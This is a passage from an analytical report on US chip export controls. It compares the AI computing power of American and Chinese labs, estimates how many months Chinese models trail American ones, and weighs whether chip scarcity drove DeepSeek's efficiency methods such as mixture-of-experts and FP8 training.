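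A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's first article mentions another figure from a Chinese government speech, 1.59 million petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the speech counted 16-bit operations, the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

None of these totals measures useful work. ChinaTalk counts an Ascend 910B as about a third of an H100, based on peak speed. But when Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, each chip did only about a sixth as much useful arithmetic as one of DeepSeek's H800s. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds a similar loss with newer chips, estimating that Nvidia's GB300 trains models eight to ten times as fast as an Ascend 950DT, with only about five times the peak speed. The Chinese-made chips, which make up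 a third of the total, may therefore provide only about half their nominal computing power in training.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A lab can avoid that delay by keeping the whole run abroad.

### Large companies and startups

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American labs used for research, training and inference. It relies on the labs' disclosures of electrical power where available, and on financial filings and studies of data centres. For Chinese companies, the available figures cover single sites or come from unconfirmed statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. A figure for DeepSeek comes from minutes of an investor meeting, reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek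 Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

| Company or site | H100-equivalents | Date | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | December 2025 | Whole lab |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | December 2025 | Whole lab |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | December 2025 | Whole lab |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | December 2025 | Whole lab |
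| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | December 2025 | Whole lab |
| ByteDance | 82,000 | 2026 | Planned Malaysian cluster only |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | November 2026 | One data centre |
| DeepSeek | about 20,000 | July 2026 | Whole company, unconfirmed |

OpenAI alone used about 87 times as much computing power as DeepSeek reported seven months later. The five American labs together used more than twice ChinaTalk's total for China. Huawei's Horinger site has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

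According to the minutes, most of DeepSeek's hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, far below the roughly 28,000 implied by SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate. Either SemiAnalysis's figure was too high, or the minutes leave out chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer or could use elsewhere.

ByteDance and Alibaba could both rent large clusters abroad, and the US government approved both as H200 buyers. Alibaba also designs its own processors. ChinaTalk estimated that its chip unit had sold about 470,000 of them, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years.

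Startups have less money and less influence over suppliers than the larger internet companies. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to those companies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the larger companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He may have meant chips that the United States had not licensed, or ones that Beijing discourages companies from buying.

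Moonshot has not published how many chips it has. It recently raised $3.5 billion, according to Cunningham, so it can afford a substantial cluster if it finds a supplier.

### Training compute

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably the largest Chinese training run for which there is a reasonable estimate. The model has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the same as Meituan's LongCat-2.0:

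6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham gives a slightly higher figure, 2.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are more than twice the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek's V4-Pro or LongCat-2.0. About 8,200 H800s running at the speed of DeepSeek's could finish the run in 90 days.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two years before K3, took more computing power to train. Meta trained all 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leading American labs no longer publish such figures. Liang reportedly told investors that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as K3.

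OpenAI could easily do a run of that size. Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and development in 2025. A tenth of that half, running for 90 days at the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, would perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek's entire reported stock of chips would perform 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, leaving none of its computing power for users or experiments.

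Experiments take up much of a lab's capacity. Cunningham suggests that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. A lab with 20 times as many chips can therefore test many more ideas, as well as train a larger model.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached a given score an average of seven months after American ones. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

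A newer Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Chinese labs made the strongest open models of 2026, so this lag is a useful guide to the gap between the countries, though it leaves out closed Chinese models. A Mozilla report also found Chinese open-weight models to be four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

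The gap looked smaller still in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 trailed only two newly released American models in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. But by late October, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader in the same ranking. On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

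In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that some of this variation comes from how the gap is measured. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in July, and the best American models scored 48 in January and 54 in May. The gap is two months if measured from the May model and six if measured from the January one. A straight line between the two American scores gives a little under five months. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models, which gives steadier results but can hide a sudden change.

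China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap between Chinese and American models at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. That figure can't be converted directly into a lag in months, because benchmark scores don't rise at a steady rate.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, it takes about two years to grow sevenfold, which is roughly the difference between the American and Chinese shares. Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Chan attributes this to efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing power abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

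### What lab leaders have said

In January 2026 Junyang Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing capacity for AI research might be ten to a hundred times China's. Tang Jie of Zhipu added that the real gap could be widening, because American labs keep their best systems closed. Stellar Moments summarises both remarks.

Liang's comments to investors in July were stronger. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he said, according to minutes that Zhang reported. He attributed differences in talent, models and applications to computing power, and said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and had about a twentieth of their computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a wider range of six to 18 months for China's AI industry as a whole.

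DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests at least some of them are genuine. He was also asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

In an unconfirmed translated transcript published by The Low Down, Liang says that DeepSeek also needs more high-quality labelled data for post-training, and that the main obstacle is time, not chips or money.

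In November, Tencent's president complained of a shortage of advanced computing power. Chi and Xu report that on 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

### Export controls or money?

If export controls are the main cause of the gap, well-funded Chinese companies should still be short of chips, and the gap should shrink when they can buy more. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted that three million H200s would help Chinese labs catch up and give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That many chips would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

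If money is the main cause of the gap in computing power, lifting the controls would help Alibaba and ByteDance but leave most startups far behind, and the gap would shrink only as Chinese companies raised and earned more. American companies spend much more. Chan notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual AI budget. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, puts Chinese startups' funding at a tenth of the American level. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

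The evidence on large companies favours the first explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about $35 billion worth of weaker Nvidia cards in 2026, which they would be unlikely to have done if money had been their main limit. Both explanations partly apply to startups, as Chan also argues. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters even with the $7.4 billion it had raised. Renting enough chips for the final run would cost only about $270 million at $2 per chip-hour, so he must have meant something much larger, such as buying a cluster for the whole research programme.

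Scarcity also reduces the number of chips a lab can buy with the same money. At the 2025 price in mainland China of about $38,000 per H200, $7.4 billion would have bought about 195,000 chips, compared with about 66,000 at the late October 2026 price. The controls can therefore slow a startup by raising its costs, even when it finds a seller.

The US government's approval of H200 sales could have helped show whether Chinese labs are limited more by access to chips or by money, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The rule on remote access may be a better test. If access to chips is the main limit, labs that depend on clusters abroad should fall further behind in 2027 as they become unable to expand those clusters. If money matters more, their progress should depend mainly on how much they can spend.

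## Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the best American models with a fraction of the computing power, and some commentators partly credit the export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were finding ways to use limited computing power more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese labs have adapted to hardware limits more than those limits have held them back.

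Scarcity caused the efficiency if, without the controls, Chinese labs would have adopted mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, low-precision training and other efficient methods later, or used them less. Showing that the labs were both short of chips and efficient doesn't prove this, because they might have been efficient anyway.

Economists call this idea induced innovation. The economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Export controls make chips in China more expensive relative to engineers' time, so by this reasoning Chinese labs would put more engineers to work on using fewer chips.

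W. E. G. Salter, another economist, objected in 1960 that a company gains from any cut in its costs, whichever input it saves. Chips are a large expense for every AI lab, so American labs have a strong reason to economise too. A simple formula gives the size of the incentive:

value of a method = share of computing saved × chip-hours used × price per chip-hour

A method that cuts computing by a fifth saves $4 million for a lab that uses 10 million chip-hours at $2 each. If export controls triple the price and cut the lab's chip-hours by two-thirds, the method still saves $4 million. An American lab that uses 200 million chip-hours at $2 each would save $80 million. However, a lab that can't buy more chips at any price may value a saved chip-hour far above the market rate, because saving computing is its only way to train a larger model. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether the controls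 made Chinese labs more efficient.

### The basic methods are older than the controls

Mixture of experts dates from 1991. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* reviewed the already substantial research on it in September 2022, a month before the first chip rule.

Google made the idea practical for large language models. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built models with up to 137 billion parameters, in which a small gating network chose a few experts for each word. One of their smaller models predicted text slightly better than the best published system while using 6 per cent as much arithmetic per word. It took 240 GPU-hours to train, about 13 per cent of the 1,888 used for the published system. The saving in GPU time was smaller than the saving in arithmetic because each GPU ran less efficiently.

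Shazeer and colleagues at Google wrote that computing power wasn't advancing fast enough to meet the demands of larger models and datasets. Google could buy any chip on the market, so a lab can feel short of computing power even without export controls.

They also ran into problems that DeepSeek would face years later. Training sent too many words to a few experts, so they added a penalty for uneven loads. Network links could also slow the GPUs. They calculated that to avoid this, an expert must do enough arithmetic for each number it sends or receives, which they could ensure by making the expert wider. DeepSeek used the same reasoning in 2026 to work out how fast V4's links had to be.

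Google then scaled the method up, and *ExpertRAG* (2025) summarises two of the steps. Google trained GShard, a translation model with more than 600 billion parameters, on 2,048 of its own chips. The Switch Transformer had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and Switch models trained up to seven times as fast as a dense model on the same computing budget.

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, December 2021) described a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters that did better overall than OpenAI's GPT-3 on 29 language tasks and took a third of the energy to train. GLaM used only 8 per cent of its parameters on each token (*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, 2022). Part of the energy saving came from newer chips, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's older V100s.

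DeepSeek published its own version of the method in January 2024. Dai and colleagues started from GShard and divided its experts into smaller ones. They also added shared experts, an idea whose prototype they credited to a 2022 paper. Their 16-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40 per cent of the computation. They said they used a mixture of experts because training large models is very expensive, and their introduction doesn't mention export controls.

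DeepSeek-V2 followed in May 2024. DeepSeek reported that training it on a given amount of text took 42.5 per cent fewer GPU hours than training its earlier 67-billion-parameter dense model. V2 activates 21 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 69 per cent less arithmetic. These figures imply that each GPU did about 45 per cent less useful arithmetic per hour on V2 than on the dense model.

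Low-precision training has a similar history. In March 2022, Nvidia announced the H100, which has circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). That September, engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel published the FP8 format that DeepSeek later used for V3. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers described a fuller method for training language models in FP8 and measured a speed-up of more than 60 per cent over BF16 on a 175-billion-parameter model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research that identifies the move from 32-bit to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers as one of the main reasons AI hardware improved.

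These dates rule out the controls as the origin of either method. The controls could still have influenced later work, because DeepSeek improved MoE models and invented multi-head latent attention (MLA) after October 2022.

### What labs with more chips did

If a shortage of chips is the main reason to use a mixture of experts, we would expect labs with plenty of chips to have kept using dense models. The table compares models from labs that had plenty of chips and labs that didn't.

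| Model | Developer | Date | Total / active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | Google | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion / 95 billion | 8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral (France) | December 2023 | 47 billion / 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 236 billion / 21 billion | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion / 405 billion | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 72 billion / 72 billion | 100% |
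| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400 billion / 17 billion | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1 trillion / 32.6 billion | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion / 5.1 billion | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 3% |

Llama 3.1 is the best evidence for the scarcity argument. Meta had plenty of chips and chose a dense model because it expected one to train more stably. Training Llama 3.1 took more than eleven times V3's pre-training compute, yet V3, released five months later, beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed almost 21 months to train Llama 3.1, so a dense model of that size was not a realistic option on that cluster.

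But Meta switched to a mixture of experts nine months later without losing access to any chips. It also trained Llama 4 in FP8. For the largest model in that family, Meta reported 390 trillion operations per second per GPU on about 32,000 GPUs, close to the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3.

Meta and OpenAI may have learned from V3, since their models in the table came out after it. Google could not have, because it had built GLaM in 2021 and announced in February 2024, three months before V2, that Gemini 1.5 used a mixture of experts. Mistral, which had far less money than Google but faced no export controls, had released Mixtral in December 2023.

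Chinese labs facing the same rules also made different choices. Alibaba was still releasing large dense models in September 2024, perhaps because it had more chips than DeepSeek. But China Telecom trained a 115-billion-parameter dense model on Huawei's slower Ascend processors, and DeepSeek itself released a 67-billion-parameter dense model more than a year after the first chip rule.

American companies went at least as far with low precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss with its expert weights in a 4-bit format eight months before DeepSeek did the same with V4. In September 2025 Nvidia reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the arithmetic in 4 bits. The model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 per cent for a version trained in FP8.

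The comparison therefore suggests that Meta and DeepSeek differed more in timing than in direction. Meta could delay switching to a mixture of experts, but DeepSeek could not. By 2025 both were building models that activate only a few per cent of their parameters.

### Which methods match the restrictions

The controls made it hard for Chinese labs to buy enough chips, and they forced Nvidia to remove particular features from the chips it could still sell them. If the missing features shaped the labs' methods, those methods should mostly compensate for what the chips lacked.

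Del Sozzo and colleagues write that DeepSeek's work on dividing training among chips made up for the H800's limited bandwidth. That is true of its decision to avoid tensor parallelism. It isn't true of most of its other methods:

| Method | What it saves | Connection to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Helps a lab with too few chips, but adds traffic between them |
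| Multi-head latent attention | Memory | Weak, since the H800 has all of the H100's memory |
| FP8 training | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Helps a lab with too few chips, if the chips have FP8 circuits |
| Limit on servers per token | Traffic between servers | Weak, since Nvidia did not slow these links |
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Strong, since Nvidia slowed the H800's NVLink |
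| Software for Ascend chips and mixed clusters | Need for Nvidia chips | Strong, since labs had much less reason to write it before the controls |

The extra traffic from a mixture of experts probably caused part of the fall in useful arithmetic per chip between the 67-billion-parameter model and V2. A lab with too few chips would still accept that loss to reduce the total arithmetic it needs, but so would a lab with little money. The use of a mixture of experts therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of the controls from that of a small budget.

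The controls have also hindered low-precision training. Labs that depended on A100s or Huawei's 910-series chips could not calculate in FP8, and the US government has not approved sales to China of Blackwell chips, which support 4-bit arithmetic.

The clearest case of induced innovation is the move away from Nvidia. Huawei designed a model to suit its own chips, Ant trained Ling on mixed hardware, and DeepSeek rewrote much of its core software for Ascend. Labs with free access to Nvidia's best chips would have had little reason to do any of this. But this work mostly reduces the disadvantage of using weaker hardware.

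Another test is whether a lab drops a method when its circumstances change. DeepSeek used nearly three times as much pre-training compute for V4-Pro as for V3, and it removed V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to. The removal suggests that the limit was a response to particular hardware. The evidence isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek hasn't said which chips trained V4, and V4 also uses fewer experts per token, which may have made the limit less necessary.

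In V4, DeepSeek kept V3's small experts, shared expert, main load-balancing method and module for predicting an extra token, and added new savings. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic per generated token and 7 per cent of its storage for keys and values. DeepSeek says it sought these savings because ordinary attention takes so much computation on long texts, which is a problem for every lab.

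V4 is a weak test because DeepSeek was still short of chips in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about twice as much compute to train as V4-Pro and still activates less than 4 per cent of its parameters. American labs with far more chips also use mixtures of experts, so labs don't seem to abandon the design once they have more compute.

### What Liang Wenfeng said about his reasons

The best direct evidence that scarcity motivated DeepSeek's efficiency work is a July 2024 interview with its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, which ChinaTalk translated. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and named the ban on advanced chips as the real obstacle. He also said DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models out of limited resources.

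Liang's account of MLA gives less support to the idea that scarcity caused the efficiency. He said that a young researcher had summarised how attention methods were developing and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. In this account the idea began with curiosity, although a shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek more willing to fund the work.

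Liang estimated at the time that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. They needed twice as much because their model structures and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. He also thought the Llama design, which the interviewer said most Chinese companies were copying, was two generations behind the international frontier in efficiency.

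This was 21 months after the first chip rule. If scarcity quickly made labs efficient, the gap should have been smaller by then. Liang's description fits a company catching up with more efficient foreign competitors, and it helps explain why V3 could improve so quickly on earlier Chinese models.

DeepSeek's engineers blamed the restrictions for the small size of their H800 network. But High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had designed its A100 cluster to save money before the restrictions began.

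### Money, prices and falling costs everywhere

Limited capital gives a lab many of the same incentives as limited chips. In 2024, when High-Flyer was paying for everything, Liang said money was not a problem. Two years later DeepSeek was raising outside funds, and he reportedly thought they were too small to train a model as large as the leading American ones. Budget limits probably explain more of DeepSeek's efficiency now than they did at the time of V2 and V3.

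Price competition is another possible cause. DeepSeek charged one yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens for V2, which the interviewer put at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba then cut their prices. Liang said DeepSeek still made a small profit, while the larger companies had much higher costs. The price war can't explain V2's efficiency, because V2 started it, but it gave every Chinese lab a reason to make its later models cheaper to run.

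DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to pursue efficiency. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 in which R1 brought in about $562,000 a day from developers, at a margin of 545 per cent over cost, which implies costs of about $87,000 a day. A company with that margin gains from efficient inference whether or not it can buy more chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, questioned whether V3's efficiency needed a special explanation at all. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he argued as follows:

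1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, thanks to better methods and hardware.
2. V3 came out about a year after comparable American models, so it should have cost about a quarter as much.
3. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he generously treated as another factor of two.
4. A cost of one-eighth would therefore have been normal.

Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. An eighth of $40 million, for example, would be $5 million, close to the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3. He concluded that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations.

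His yearly factor of four is a guess, but older figures are close to it. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. They also mention a company's claim to have matched GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the cost, a factor of about 3.2 a year. Most of that progress came before the chip controls.

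Amodei supports strict export controls and runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Liang had put Chinese labs a factor of four behind in mid-2024, but DeepSeek was close to the international trend by the end of that year. Falling costs across the industry don't explain why DeepSeek caught up so quickly, and a shortage of chips may have been part of the reason.

Distillation from American models is another possible cause. It can give a model skills that would otherwise take more computing and data to develop, so it makes a lab look more efficient than its own methods are. Chan told Congress that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns. He did not think these fully explained Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much and Chinese labs have published real innovations. Distillation also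 can't explain V3's design or how fast its chips ran.

According to the investor minutes that Zhang reported, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and has a twentieth of their computing power. These figures allow a rough check on how efficient DeepSeek has become. Its computing power should be compared with what the American leaders had when their models were at DeepSeek's present level. The calculation below assumes that the leaders' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the total computing power of AI chips sold, and that the computing needed for a given result falls by three-quarters each year.

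| Lag | DeepSeek's computing power as a share of the leaders' at that time | Share it would need on the normal trend |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 18 months | about 1/5 | 1/8 |

DeepSeek would be about twice as efficient as the trend if it lagged by 12 months, but somewhat less efficient than the trend if it lagged by 18. This estimate is very uncertain because DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Amodei's factor of four also includes cheaper hardware, and if the computing needed fell more slowly than that, DeepSeek would look more efficient. Still, DeepSeek need not be far more efficient than American labs to explain the figures. Much of its apparently exceptional efficiency may come from following a year or so behind them.

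### What the statistical studies measure

Jin and colleagues looked for the effect of the chip controls in published research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving computing power, such as "quantization", "memory footprint" and "training cost". They counted authors in China and the United States each quarter and measured how the difference changed from its level just before October 2022. The number of authors in China rose relative to the number in the United States in areas such as compressing models, adapting them with less computing power and running them on small devices.

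This is consistent with induced innovation, but the study compared the number of efficiency papers, not their share of each country's research. Suppose a tenth of AI papers in both countries are about efficiency. If China's total rises from 1,000 to 3,000 and America's from 1,000 to 2,000, the gap in efficiency papers grows from zero to 100, although neither country has changed its emphasis. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI research grew rapidly overall.

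The study also provides little evidence about the methods that matter most here. Its search terms include "low precision", but not "mixture of experts" or "FP8". OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from a worldwide rush into large language models. Jin and colleagues describe their results as an association.

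Evidence from an earlier rule comes closer to showing cause and effect. In 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of products with possible military uses. It had planned to restrict 77 categories of product but removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the exempted ones, before and after the rule.

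Companies that lost access increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to companies that kept it. They applied for more patents both in the restricted technologies and in unrelated fields. The response was strongest among their Chinese suppliers, whose patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled.

These results make it more plausible that the chip controls also led Chinese companies to innovate. However, the companies in the study were suppliers, not AI labs, so they are more like Huawei than DeepSeek. A patent application also doesn't show that a method saves anything. If the same pattern holds for AI, the controls should affect Chinese chip design and manufacturing most.

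A third study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, examined 30 semiconductor companies based in the United States and allied countries. Those affected by the October 2022 rule increased their research spending by 68 per cent over two years, compared with 27 per cent for unaffected companies. The study attributes this partly to the boom in AI chips, which the affected companies were already selling. It tests whether the controls hurt the sellers' research and provides no evidence about Chinese labs.

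### Efficient methods take chips to find

Scarcity can also slow the search for efficient methods, because a lab usually has to train models to find out which designs work. Dai and colleagues began with small models of about two billion parameters, training each on 100 billion tokens. They then trained the 16-billion-parameter version on two trillion tokens and did early work on one with 145 billion parameters. The 16-billion-parameter run alone took:

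6 × 2.8 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

At 24 per cent utilisation, the 10,000 A100s in High-Flyer's cluster could do that in about half a day. A startup with 256 A100s would need almost three weeks. DeepSeek had fewer chips than Google, but it had enough to test new designs at a scale that most small labs could not.

Later experiments, such as the runs comparing FP8 with BF16 before V3, were larger. Huawei saved some computing power by simulating designs, but a simulation of training speed can't predict how well a model will learn. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects of their own choosing when computing power is available. A tighter shortage would reduce that work first.

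Efficient methods also help labs that already have more chips. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more labs reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every lab do better on its existing budget.

Suppose one lab has 20 times as much computing power as another, and both adopt a method that doubles what they can do with each chip. Both can now train models that used to need twice as many chips, but the ratio between them is still 20 to one. If each doubling of effective computing power improves a model by about the same amount, the gap in performance also stays the same.

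A method gives a lab an advantage only until its competitors use it too, and DeepSeek has published detailed descriptions of most of its methods and the weights of its main models. Amodei expected American labs to apply DeepSeek's improvements to much larger training runs. Those labs publish far less about their own methods, so DeepSeek learns less from them in return.

Pilz and colleagues identify one situation in which efficiency does help a smaller lab catch up. Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. Once the leading lab is near the ceiling, more computing power helps it very little, and a lab with fewer chips can come close to matching it. Efficient methods should therefore help Chinese labs catch up sooner on routine work than on the hardest problems, where more computing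 power still noticeably improves a model.
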